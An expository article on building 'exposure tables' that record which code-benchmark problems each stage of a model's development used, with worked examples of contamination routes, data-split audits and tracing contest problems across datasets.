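# Exposure tables for code-generation benchmarks: auditing training, selection and evaluation data

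## Code benchmarks, contamination and exposure tables

An exposure table records which programming problems each part of a code model's development has used, and how. Researchers need one when they report a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that measures how well a model writes programs. The score loses its meaning if the model or its developers had already worked with those problems. "Exposure table" is a descriptive name, not a settled term. Developers usually publish this information in pieces, as data-composition tables, descriptions of data splits and appendices on decontamination, which is the removal of training items that match evaluation problems.

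### How a code benchmark works

Each problem has a statement in ordinary language, often with a function header or a few sample inputs and outputs. The model writes a program, and the evaluation software runs it on a set of tests, which are inputs paired with correct outputs. The program counts as a solution only if it passes every test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the HumanEval benchmark. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, since programmers count positions from zero. Chen and colleagues ran the programs because comparing their text with a reference solution works badly. Many different programs do the same job, and in their measurements wrong programs often looked more like the reference solution than correct ones did.

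Most benchmarks hide the tests from the model so a program cannot pass by returning memorised answers. Hidden tests can still be too weak to reject wrong programs. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, checked accepted solutions by hand and judged 30% of those on HumanEval and 60% of those on APPS, another benchmark, to be wrong. Their model had tried each problem hundreds or thousands of times, so a wrong program was more likely to pass by luck than it would be with a single attempt.

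The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. A model produces different programs on different tries, so one run gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n = 200 programs per problem and counted the number c that passed. From these they estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes, as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

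averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so 34 passing programs out of 200 give 0.17. That happens to be the success rate of their largest Codex model on the odd-numbers problem. The choice of k matters a great deal: Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

### The benchmarks and where their problems come from

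For an audit, the origin of a benchmark's problems matters more than their difficulty. HumanEval has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues wrote them by hand because their training data came from GitHub, which already held solutions to problems from many other sources. MBPP, introduced by Austin, Odena and colleagues in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), has 974 short Python problems written by crowdworkers. Each has three tests, which are included in the prompt. Austin and colleagues set aside 10 problems as prompt examples, 374 for training, 500 for the final test and the remaining 90 for validation. A developer who reports having "trained on MBPP" may therefore have used the training problems as intended, or may have contaminated the evaluation by training on the test problems.

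Three larger collections draw on programming contests. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) gathers 10,000 problems from sites such as Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces and splits them evenly between training and test. CodeContests, which Li, Choi and colleagues built for their AlphaCode system, combines a fresh copy of Codeforces problems with two older collections. It is split by date, with 13,328 problems for training, 117 later ones for validation and 165 still later ones for test. *TACO* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023) has 26,443 problems, about seven in ten of which came from APPS, CodeContests or both, so the same Codeforces problem can appear in all three collections.

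*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on dates to guard against contamination. It collects problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and tags each with its release date, so that an evaluator can limit a model's test to problems newer than the model.

SWE-bench Verified tests a different skill, repairing existing software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub into tasks. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and its changes must pass the tests that came with the human fix. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, leaving a subset of 500. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the subset, partly because of contamination,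 according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

### From pretraining to a reported score

Code models now go through several stages, and problems can arise at each. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages for six open language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text and code. The largest of the six was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team then continued training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, a stage it calls mid-training.

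This model next goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a verifier scores the outcomes, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A verifier is any model or program that judges candidate solutions; for code, the simplest one is a set of tests. The K2 Team trained separate versions for separate kinds of task, merged them into one model, and finished with fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Other projects order these steps differently, and many skip pretraining by starting from a model that somebody else has trained, called the base model. Those projects inherit the base model's exposure to the data it was trained on.

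Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved states of the model. Developers have to choose among them, and also choose the settings, the prompt and the rule for picking an answer. Careful teams make these choices on a development set, a group of problems reserved for that purpose and kept apart from the final evaluation. Li, Choi and colleagues, for example, tuned the randomness of AlphaCode's output on their validation problems.

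AlphaCode also shows how elaborate answer selection can be. It generated up to a million programs for a problem, discarded about 99% of them for failing the example tests in the statement, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. The grouping required extra test inputs, which came from a second model that Li, Choi and colleagues had trained partly on hidden test inputs. An audit of only the program-writing model would miss that training data.

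Evaluation happens throughout model development, not just at the end. The K2 Team used its evaluation findings to guide later data and training, and it chose its pretraining mix based on predicted benchmark scores. This isn't improper, but it means that benchmark scores can shape a model before its main training run begins.

A *component* is any step that shapes the reported system: the base model, fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning data, verifier, selection rule, or the prompt and the software around the model. A held-out problem is one reserved for the final evaluation, and the term is incomplete unless the developer states which components the problem was absent from. For example, Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned their own model for SWE-bench on tasks from 37 repositories, none of which were among the 12 in the test. This kept the test repositories out of the fine-tuning data, but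 it had no effect on what CodeLlama, their base model, had already been trained on.

### Three routes of contamination

Exposure occurs when a component uses a problem, its solution, its tests or a model's score on it. Contamination is exposure that can let a system score by some route other than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues at Cohere, 2024) gives the standard division of these routes for code: direct leakage, leakage through synthetic data, and overfitting to a test set during model selection.

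Direct leakage means that the evaluation problems themselves are in the training data. Matton and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories for the text of every HumanEval problem and found all of them. The median problem appeared 99 times and the rarest 43 times. This shows that the benchmark is hard to avoid, though not that any given model trained on it. They came closer to showing that by giving a commercial model a HumanEval problem about checking a string, cut off mid-sentence before the property to check. The model supplied the missing definition, which is too specific to guess: a string is "happy" if it has at least three letters and every three consecutive letters are distinct. The paper also describes a slower path, in which outside users send benchmark problems to a company's model when they test it, and the company may later turn samples of that traffic into training data.

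Synthetic data, meaning training examples written by another model, can contain altered versions of benchmark problems. Matton and colleagues compared HumanEval and MBPP with evol-instruct, a popular synthetic set of about 110,000 prompts, and found many close matches. Some could be coincidence, such as two requests for the perimeter of a square. Others are hard to explain that way. For example, both HumanEval and evol-instruct have a function called make_a_pile that stacks n levels of stones by a rule about odd and even numbers. When the group added evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data of one of Cohere's models, the model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on their new benchmark did not change. They leave open whether evol-instruct had copied the benchmarks or only covered the same small range of short, easy exercises. The new benchmark is also harder,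 so easy exercises might not have helped there.

Choosing checkpoints by their benchmark scores can cause overfitting even when no benchmark text has leaked. If a team keeps whichever checkpoint does best on HumanEval, the published HumanEval score partly reflects that choice. Matton and colleagues liken this practice to p-hacking, the search through many analyses for one that gives a significant result. Their evidence is indirect. Across 28 models, scores on HumanEval and the new benchmark correlated strongly, but some models' ranks shifted. Mistral Large ranked first on HumanEval and fifth on the new benchmark, while Claude 3 Haiku ranked eighth and fourteenth. Selection could cause such shifts, but so could either kind of leakage or a difference in what the problems demand. The group did not observe anyone choosing a checkpoint, and measuring the effect of selection requires a different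 kind of experiment.

The new benchmark, Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), has 161 problems with a median of four tests each. Annotators with competitive programming experience wrote the problems from scratch or took inspiration from textbooks that were not freely available online. Reviewers checked that each problem was hard to find on the web, and rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. Annotators also had to write problems that a strong internal Cohere model could not solve, which probably makes the benchmark harder for that model and its close relatives than for others. Matton and colleagues published LBPP in full and expected it to leak too, so it can be treated as uncontaminated only for models trained before its release in 2024.

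### What an exposure table contains

An exposure table has a row for each component and a column for each problem source or evaluation set. A problem source is where a problem originally comes from, such as a contest site, a repository or a benchmark's authors. Each entry states the kind of exposure. The small table below describes an imaginary project that fine-tunes a published base model on TACO, chooses a checkpoint on the validation problems of CodeContests, and reports its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench problems newer than both the base model and TACO. For brevity, the columns name datasets, but a full table would trace them to their sources.

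| Component | TACO training problems | CodeContests validation problems | LiveCodeBench problems in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Unknown: developer has not disclosed the training data | Unknown, for the same reason | No exact copy: every problem is newer than the model |
| Fine-tuning data | Statements and solutions used for training | Possible: TACO takes in problems from CodeContests | No exact copy: every problem is newer than TACO |
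| Choice of checkpoint | No use | Scores used to pick the checkpoint | No use |

Even this three-row table reveals a possible problem. If TACO contains some of the validation problems, the project has been choosing its checkpoint partly on problems the model trained on, and may have picked the checkpoint that memorised them best. The final test would still be unseen, so the only harm would be a worse model than the project could have chosen. Readers can work this out only because the table lists training and selection in separate rows.

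*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) makes a similar distinction, using a map that closely resembles an exposure table. Its system, ModSleuth, reads the public documents of a model release and maps the models and datasets that the release depended on. A dependency is direct if it affects the model's weights, and indirect if it only influences the developers' decisions. The map for Olmo 3, an open model, showed training data derived from IFEval, an instruction-following test that the developers also used to evaluate the model. Such facts are often scattered across technical reports, dataset pages and code, so it is useful to collect them in one table.

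A single sentence such as "we decontaminated our data" cannot replace the table, because it doesn't specify the component, the method or the kind of use. One paper can include both decontaminated and untreated components. Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-2 models, whose GitHub training data they had cleared of likely overlap with APPS, with GPT-Neo, whose GitHub data had gone through no such step. "Decontaminated" can also refer to very different checks. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped repositories that matched certain keywords, along with code whose function headers matched those in APPS. Other teams look for long runs of identical text, which a renamed variable can break. Finally, deleting training files doesn't remove the exposure that occurs when someone picks a checkpoint by its benchmark score.

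*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) audits system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. On direct contamination, its coding manual gives a document a score of 2 for naming a safeguard, such as an overlap check or a genuinely held-out set, and 1 for offering only an assurance.

*CIDR* (2026), a paper on a dataset of industrial source code, shows how much more a developer can disclose. It describes removing every file that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a solution from HumanEval, MBPP or their translations into other programming languages. The filter removed 907 of 404,720 files, and the paper breaks that number down by benchmark. Translated MBPP tasks accounted for 697 of the files, 380 of which matched through one generic idiom for splitting a list in PHP. An auditor can copy this into a table with the training corpus as the row and the benchmarks as the columns. The entry would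 read "no file shares 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark solution". The corpus could still contain files that repeat only a problem's statement, and the table needs a separate row for the choice of checkpoint.

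## Choosing the rows, columns and entries of the table

An auditor should start with the rows, because readers can question a wrong entry but are unlikely to notice a missing row. Three rows were enough for the imaginary project above, but a real project needs more. Developers tend to forget the components that involve no training data.

### Rows

The obvious rows are the base model, the fine-tuning data, the reinforcement learning data and the choice of checkpoint. An auditor can find the rest by going through the project in order and asking at each step whether a person or a program used programming problems to decide anything.

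One such step is difficulty filtering, in which teams often drop problems that are too easy or too hard to teach the model much before reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, dropped every problem that AceReason-Nemotron-7B solved in all eight attempts and every problem that DeepSeek-R1-0528 failed eight times, which left about 9,800. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for open models, filters with the model about to be trained and removes any problem that model solves in all four attempts. A filter model that has memorised a problem will solve it easily, so the filter's own training data affects which problems remain. The row should name the filter model and the number of attempts.

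Prompts need a row because they often contain worked examples, and the table should record where those examples come from. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a paper on an agent that turns business questions into database queries, reports that one example meant for a rival system's prompt existed only in the test split. The software had silently skipped it, so nothing leaked, but the prompt had no example showing when to decline a question.

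The same project had a worse problem in its scaffold, the software around the model. The agent used a list of phrases to recognise ambiguous questions, and five of them could only have come from the test questions. This exposure did not involve training. With those phrases, the agent would have scored well on the category that the paper's main claim depends on. The developers deleted them before the test run, but call the result "a single frozen evaluation with disclosed prior exposure". Whoever wrote the phrases had seen test content, and nobody can tell which other design decisions it influenced.

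A scaffold row is useful only if it identifies the scaffold. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small audit, describes a recurring pattern in which two papers report scores on the same benchmark with different scaffolds and neither specifies its scaffold.

Trained verifiers need their own row, as AlphaCode's test-input generator showed. Models that write training material, such as solutions or deliberately faulty programs, need one too.

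Stopping rules are easy to miss because they don't change the training data. *DHRCL* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for code models, trains the model in stages of increasing difficulty and reserves some problems for deciding when to change stage and when to stop training. The model is never trained directly on those problems, but its scores on them determine how long it trains and on what data.

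Developers also tend to forget the row for failure analysis, which may happen months before training. Researchers run an existing model on a benchmark, read its failures and invent a method to fix them, so every problem they read has influenced the method. Few people can reconstruct this from memory, so it helps to keep a record. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study outside coding, has a numbered log of every contact that the researchers or their tools had with held-out material. They wrote all but one of the entries before the contact happened. The log includes file uploads to a chatbot, including fourteen files sent to claude.ai for a review. Matton and colleagues raised the concern that companies train on what users send them, so logging uploads is a sensible precaution.

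### Columns

Any group of problems that the developers treated differently should have its own column, even if it shares a dataset with other groups.

*Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) includes a code experiment that would be easy to put into columns. A model learns from four kinds of coding problem in succession. For each kind, the researchers set aside 120 problems for training, 100 for evaluation, and two groups of 40 for developing the method. The evaluation problems overlap with neither the training nor the development problems. Training used one visible test per problem, which the researchers picked with a fixed formula so that nobody could choose a convenient one. They used the full tests only for evaluation and audits. An auditor would draw four columns for each kind of problem and note that training used a single test per problem.

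Column headings should name original sources rather than datasets where possible, because several datasets may draw on the same site. The reinforcement learning problems in *Rufus-Air* come from four datasets, but across those datasets about 8,700 problems, or 30%, come from Codeforces.

Each heading also needs the number of problems, because the same benchmark name can refer to different sets of problems. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* uses the term "silent subsetting" for reporting a partial evaluation as if it were the full one. Testing on a subset is often reasonable, since a full run can be expensive, but readers need to know that a subset was used.

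### Entries

Free-form entries soon become impossible to compare, so the auditor should fix a short vocabulary before filling anything in. Seven terms cover most cases:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Statement seen | The component received the problem's description |
| Solution seen | The component received a program that solves the problem, whether a person or a model wrote it |
| Tests used as reward | Results on the problem's tests affected a training reward |
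| Score used for a choice | Results on the problem helped someone choose a checkpoint, setting, threshold, prompt or method |
| Inspected by researchers | People working on the system read the problem or a model's attempts at it |
| None | A stated check found no exposure |
| Unknown | Nobody has reported a check that could settle the matter |

One cell can hold several of these kinds of exposure, which need separate terms because they pass on very different amounts of information. A model that has seen a solution may repeat it. A model rewarded for passing tests is not shown them, but over many attempts it can learn which programs pass. Choosing among three checkpoints by their scores passes on much less information. Inspection acts through the researchers' own ideas, so its effect is the hardest to measure.

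If no existing entry describes a case accurately, it is better to add a new one. In *DHRCL*, the reference solutions never appear in the model's input, but the reward depends partly on how closely the structure of the model's program resembles that of the reference. The new entry "solution used in reward" would be accurate here, since "solution seen" overstates the exposure and "none" is false.

### Why "none" and "unknown" must differ

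An entry of "none" means that a search found no exposure, while "unknown" means that nobody has reported a finding. If a table leaves both cells blank, readers can't tell a developer who searched carefully from one who never searched.

If a cell is left blank, readers can't tell whether anyone searched for overlap or removed what they found. *ReMaRL* (2026), for example, trained diffusion language models on KodCode-Light-RL-10K, a set of coding problems, and searched it for overlap with the paper's evaluation benchmarks. The search found a near-duplicate of a HumanEval problem, meaning a problem that differs in wording or code but asks for essentially the same program. Both versions ask for a function called select_words that picks out words by their number of consonants, and both use "Mary had a little lamb" as an example. *ReMaRL* removed the problem from the training data.

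*ReMaRL* also checked the public code of four other projects that had trained on the same data. One project's code loads every problem without an overlap filter, but it can also read a locally prepared file, so the rows used in the published run remain uncertain. GDPO keeps problems with at least three tests, and the near-duplicate has six, so it would pass that filter. MAPG and SPG have released no code for loading their coding data. All four should be marked "unknown" for exposure to HumanEval, with the reason beside each entry so that an auditor knows what to ask for. *ReMaRL* notes that its check covers public code and doesn't establish what any published run used or how much a score changed.

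This also affects projects that the check did not cover. *DHRCL* trains on KodCode and reports results on HumanEval, which it describes as an external benchmark. But *KodCode* had reported 94 potentially contaminated questions in its larger collection, so the word "external" alone justifies only an entry of "unknown".

An entry of "none" needs a count and a method so that readers can see what the check might have missed. *Rufus-Air* provides both. Of 1,055 evaluation problems, none has the same opening as a training problem, and none shares five or more 60-character sequences with a training problem. This check would catch copied text but could miss a reworded problem. The developers also checked where the problems came from. They found no training problems from LeetCode. The AtCoder training problems were older than the AtCoder problems in the test, but this finding covers only problems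 whose origin the developers could establish.

Positive entries need the same detail. *ReMaRL* sets aside 156 training problems as possible matches. These include uncertain matches and common beginners' exercises, so without an explanation, readers would mistake the number for 156 leaks. *ReMaRL* also gives the exact version of the dataset, so anyone can repeat the search.

### A benchmark used for both design and testing

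*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-bench Verified to design a method, train a model and test it. The paper reports this openly, so it is a good one to turn into a table.

The agent is a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, that repairs software by running commands and editing files. A diagnostic study first compared ways to use extra attempts on all 500 issues in the benchmark. Asking the agent to recheck its own patch did little, since 78% to 85% of the rechecks changed no code. Varying its working instructions was more promising. When the agent ran under eight different sets of instructions, at least one of the eight runs produced a correct patch for 305 issues. The best practical procedure varied the place and type of edit, then ran the agent's own test with and without the patch to see whether the patch made a difference. It solved 264 issues, against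 234 for eight ordinary attempts.

These results led Mohsin and colleagues to train the agent to search more widely and write better tests. They trained it on 230 of the 500 issues and held out the other 270. They fine-tuned it on 5,061 recorded attempts at the 230 issues, giving more weight to attempts that had produced good patches. In the reinforcement learning stage, the agent wrote both a patch and a test for it. The reward was higher if the patch passed the benchmark's tests and if the agent's own test caught faulty patches, some of which another model, Claude Opus 4.8, had written. The agent never saw the benchmark's tests or their results, but its reward depended on them.

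Of the 270 remaining issues, 180 come from repositories that also supplied training issues and 90 come from other repositories. The two groups need separate columns because an agent can learn a project's layout and conventions from one issue and use them on another. The table also includes SWE-bench Pro, one of the outside benchmarks on which Mohsin and colleagues tested the trained agent.

| Component | 230 training issues | 180 held-out issues, training repositories | 90 held-out issues, other repositories | 731 SWE-bench Pro issues |
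|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Diagnostic study and method design | Inspected by researchers; score used for a choice | Inspected by researchers; score used for a choice | Inspected by researchers; score used for a choice | Unknown: no use reported |
| Fine-tuning data | Statement and solutions seen | None, by issue list; other issues from these repositories seen | None, by issue list and repository | None: all examples come from the 230 issues |
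| Reinforcement learning | Statement seen; tests used as reward | None, by issue list; other issues from these repositories seen | None, by issue list and repository | None: all tasks come from the 230 issues |
| Number of attempts compared in reinforcement learning | Unknown: no use reported | Score used for a choice | Score used for a choice | Unknown: no use reported |

The second row is why Mohsin and colleagues define "held-out" narrowly, as "excluded from SFT and RL training" (supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). They add that all 270 issues appeared in the diagnostic study, so the split tests issues the model had not trained on, but within a benchmark that had already shaped the method. If the diagnostic study had found a weakness peculiar to the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a method designed to fix it would do well on the 270 issues but might do little elsewhere.

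The last row comes from an appendix. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts by the agent at each issue. Mohsin and colleagues tried groups of 4, 6 and 16 attempts, which gave pass@1 scores of 41.5%, 43.0% and 43.3% on the held-out issues. They say they used six because 16 gave only a small gain for more than twice as many attempts. They didn't take the highest score, so this choice can hardly have inflated the result. But they still based it on held-out scores, and a row for training data alone would not include it.

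Columns this detailed let readers compare scores across groups of issues. Between the base model and the final agent, pass@1 rose from 33.9% to 45.7% on the training issues, from 33.3% to 44.4% on the 180 issues from the same repositories, and from 28.9% to 40.0% on the 90 others. These are gains of 11.8, 11.1 and 11.1 percentage points. If the agent had mainly memorised fixes, it should have gained far more on the issues it trained on. Mohsin and colleagues take the similar gains as a sign that the training transfers, which seems right for exposure through training. But the comparison can't measure the effect of exposure through the diagnostic study, because all three groups of issues went through it.

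Only outside benchmarks can help test whether the method is just fitted to SWE-bench Verified. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 24.2% to 31.8% on SWE-PolyBench and from 15.7% to 20.2% on SWE-bench Pro. The first gain is about as large as the one on the held-out issues and the second is smaller, so the method is not fitted to SWE-bench Verified alone. Mohsin and colleagues note that these tests don't rule out exposure of the base model, which may have been pretrained on the public repositories.

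SWE-bench Lite, one of the outside benchmarks in the paper, is a selection from the original SWE-bench tasks, as is SWE-bench Verified. Some SWE-bench Lite issues could be among the 230 used for training, so an auditor should compare the two lists before entering "none".

The other detail is that the prompt for rechecking a patch includes an instruction to run the issue's FAIL_TO_PASS tests. In SWE-bench, these are the tests that a correct fix must turn from failing to passing, and they help decide the score. Mohsin and colleagues state that the agent received no feedback from the grader, so the wording may just be imprecise. The results support their statement: the agent solved 184 issues with rechecking and 189 with a single attempt, whereas access to these tests should have helped a great deal. An auditor should still ask which tests the agent's tools could run, and enter "unknown" until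 there is an answer.

### When "held-out" refers to rules

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) use "held-out" for rules of a programming language rather than for problems. They ask whether a model that reads about a behaviour during midtraining will adopt it if later fine-tuning never demonstrates it. One experiment tracks eight rules of an invented language, "Python 4". The midtraining documents cover all eight, but the fine-tuning examples use only four, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The other four, such as writing AND in capitals, are the held-out rules.

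For coding tasks, Baines and colleagues adapted problems from five public datasets and had GPT-5.6 models write solutions in Python 4. They sorted the problems by whether the solution used a held-out rule, and published the counts for each dataset. The training split has 1,061 "held-in" and 2,268 "held-out" problems, and the evaluation split has 1,024 of each. The 2,268 "held-out" problems are a part of the training split that the researchers never used, though someone skimming the table could mistake them for the final test. Likewise, the "held-in" evaluation problems are those whose solutions need none of the held-out rules, not problems used for training.

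The disclosure supports firm conclusions about the rules. The largest model used the held-out rules 74.6% of the time when its midtraining had covered Python 4 and 0.4% of the time when it had not, so it had not picked them up elsewhere. Fine-tuning on 1,024 examples that left those rules out lowered the 74.6% rate to 49.6%. Fine-tuning on some of the rules apparently made the model less likely to use the others.

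Two of the five datasets draw on Codeforces and two on Codewars, so a training problem from one dataset could reappear as an evaluation problem from another. Counts by dataset cannot rule this out, so without other evidence the entry for shared problems has to be "unknown". Such overlap would hardly affect the finding about rules, because seeing a problem in training would not teach the model to write AND in capitals, but it matters more for the share of coding problems that the models solve.

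Baines and colleagues also plotted the model's success on some held-out problems during a reinforcement learning run. The entry for those problems should be "inspected by researchers". It would be "score used for a choice" only if the curve had influenced a decision, such as when to stop the run.

### Training on the test problems openly

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, go further and train on the problems they test on. They study how a model can learn when the only available check is incomplete. A program that fails one of a problem's public tests is wrong, but one that passes them all may be wrong too. Among programs from their smaller base model that passed the public tests, 20.7% were wrong on CodeContests and 64.5% on TACO. Their method therefore makes failed programs less likely and never directly rewards a program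 for passing.

In the main experiments by Xu and colleagues, training and evaluation use the same problems but different tests. On CodeContests, the training reward uses an average of 1.9 tests per problem, and the final score uses 12. On LiveCodeBench, the numbers are 2.6 and 40. An exposure table would have "statement seen" and "public tests used as reward" in the column for the test problems. The choice of checkpoint needs a different entry, because it was based on the model's behaviour in training on these problems but not on its scores. Xu and colleagues kept the last checkpoint before the model's output became erratic, judged by its entropy, a measure of randomness.

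With this method, the smaller model's pass@16 on CodeContests rose from 41.2% to 50.5%. Training took up to 150 steps with 16 problems each, so the model could have trained on each of the 239 problems about ten times. The result shows how much a model can improve on a fixed set of problems by training on them with weak feedback, but not how well it would do on new ones. Comparing methods is still fair because all of them had the same exposure. GRPO, a standard method that does reward passing programs, reached only 43.8%.

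This evaluation set has 239 problems, while the original CodeContests test split has 165, so it must include others. Xu and colleagues say they took the set from an earlier project, and an auditor would have to check that project to find out which problems the set contains.

They also tested the models trained on CodeContests on three other benchmarks. GRPO's gain disappeared on two of them, where its score fell below the base model's, from 13.6% to 12.7% on TACO and from 34.4% to 32.6% on LiveCodeBench. The new method raised the base model's score on all three, to 15.8% on TACO, to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, and from 22.9% to 32.1% on a set of Codeforces problems.

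The columns for TACO, the Codeforces set and LiveCodeBench should not all have the same entry, although Xu and colleagues describe all three benchmarks as unseen. TACO and the Codeforces set may both share problems with CodeContests, so each needs a problem-by-problem comparison before its entry can be "none". LiveCodeBench's problems are newer than CodeContests, which rules out exact copies. The rise in score on LiveCodeBench from 34.4% to 40.6% is therefore the best evidence in the paper that the method helps with new problems.

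## Tracing datasets back to their original problems

Several entries above are marked "unknown" because two datasets with different names draw on the same contest site and nobody has compared them problem by problem. To settle these entries, an auditor has to trace each dataset back to the sites its problems came from.

### How one problem gets several names

Large collections of contest problems usually contain older collections. CodeContests, for example, includes Description2Code and CodeNet, which Li, Choi and colleagues added only to the training set. *CodeNet* (2021) contains 4,053 problems from two Japanese sites, Aizu and AtCoder. *Codehacks* (2025), a paper on a dataset of Codeforces test cases, reports that CodeContests covers five sites when this older material is included.

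TACO combines APPS, CodeContests and Description2Code with problems that Li, Fu and colleagues crawled from four sites, for a total of ten sites. They attribute TACO's LeetCode problems to APPS. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not name LeetCode as a source in the APPS paper, so an auditor who relied on that paper could wrongly enter "none" for LeetCode.

*HARDTESTGEN* (2025), a paper on generating better tests for contest problems, combines 47,136 problems from AtCoder, Codeforces, CodeContests, TACO and the Chinese site Luogu. Luogu reposts problems from other sites, including AtCoder and Codeforces, in mirror sections. An Aizu problem can pass through CodeNet, CodeContests and TACO into this collection, under a new dataset name at each step.

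| Collection | Contest sites | Older collections inside it |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | AtCoder, Codeforces, Codewars, Kattis, LeetCode | None named |
| *CodeNet* | Aizu, AtCoder | None named |
| CodeContests, training | Aizu, AtCoder, CodeChef, Codeforces, HackerEarth | Description2Code, CodeNet |
| CodeContests, validation and test | Codeforces | None |
| TACO | Aizu, AtCoder, CodeChef, Codeforces, Codewars, GeeksforGeeks, HackerEarth, HackerRank, Kattis, LeetCode | APPS, CodeContests, Description2Code |
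| *HARDTESTGEN* | 13 sites, including AtCoder, Codeforces and SPOJ | TACO, and the Codeforces part of CodeContests |
| LiveCodeBench | AtCoder, Codeforces, LeetCode | None named |

Li, Fu and colleagues looked for shared problems by comparing web links first, then problem text with spaces and line breaks removed. They found 3,392 problems in both APPS and CodeContests, and they report that 37.78% of TACO, about 9,990 problems, overlaps with APPS. APPS has only 10,000 problems, half of them in its test split, so TACO must contain nearly all of APPS. TACO's test split has only 1,000 problems, so about 4,000 or more APPS test problems must be in TACO's training split. A developer who trains on TACO and tests on APPS is therefore testing mostly on training problems.

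New benchmarks can contain old problems too. *VeriContest* (2026) requires models to write Rust programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness, but its 1,006 problems come from LeetCode and Codeforces. A model trained on data from either site may already have seen the problem statements and ordinary solutions.

### Giving each problem one identifier

The remedy is a canonical identifier, a label that stays the same whichever dataset a problem arrives in. The procedure has four steps:

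1. Recover the original link or contest number of every item.
2. Convert it to a standard form, such as site, contest and problem. For example, Codeforces 177_C2 is the second version of problem C in contest 177.
3. Merge the items that share an identifier, keeping a list of the datasets they came from.
4. Divide the merged problems between training, development and final test.

Merging has to come before splitting, or copies of a problem can end up on both sides.

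The first step depends on how well the dataset's developers kept their records. CodeNet has a single file that lists the origin of every problem. CodeContests is harder to trace. *HARDTESTGEN* used only its Codeforces problems because the others lacked usable problem numbers. A developer who has already trained on all of CodeContests can't leave those other problems out of the audit. The problems need temporary identifiers and an entry of "unknown" until someone matches them to their originals by other means.

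Some problems also have more than one valid identifier. *A-ProS* (2026), a paper on a programming system that combines several models, uses 167 problems from the World Finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams. Codeforces hosts these problems in its Gym, an archive of outside contests. The canonical identifier should give the ICPC year and problem, with the Gym link as an alias, because copies may have reached the training data through another archive. Codeforces also runs paired rounds for stronger and weaker contestants, and the two rounds share some problems under different contest numbers.

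Merging datasets by problem identifier misses reposts that have lost their original link. *HARDTESTGEN* handles these by comparing the statements of problems from different sites. It breaks each statement into overlapping sequences of three items and divides the number of sequences that the two statements share by the number that occur in either. If the result is above 0.7, it treats the two as one problem.

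### Following links from Verina to LeetCode

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write formal specifications, which state in the proof language Lean exactly what a program must do. Much of the training data came from LeetCode. One of the test benchmarks was Verina (*VERINA*, 2025), where 43 of the 189 problem descriptions link to LeetCode problems. *AUXSPEC* used these links to remove benchmark problems from its training data.

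Those 43 links lead to 36 LeetCode problems, since some Verina problems share a source. The filters removed 166 training samples derived from 32 of the 36, and another 21 derived from the project's own 300 test problems. A recount of the final training data found no samples from either group. The 32 problems had produced about five samples each, because one problem can yield separate examples of writing a specification, writing a program and repairing either. Filtering by problem identifier catches all of these at once.

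The other 146 Verina problems have no such link. Verina includes 81 problems from student coursework, 59 from the CloverBench collection and 49 from MBPP-DFY-50, which is based on MBPP. The students could take problems from LeetCode or LiveCodeBench, so a coursework problem without a link may still come from LeetCode, AtCoder or Codeforces, all of which supplied training problems for *AUXSPEC*. A short MBPP exercise could also match an easy LeetCode problem.

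Wang and colleagues state that their training data are disjoint from the evaluation benchmarks. The link check supports an entry of "none, by LeetCode link" for the 43 problems, but the other 146 should stay "unknown" until someone checks them another way. With Verina's original prompts, the larger model wrote a correct specification on the first attempt 84.5% of the time. Separate scores for the two groups would help readers judge whether the unchecked problems raised that figure.

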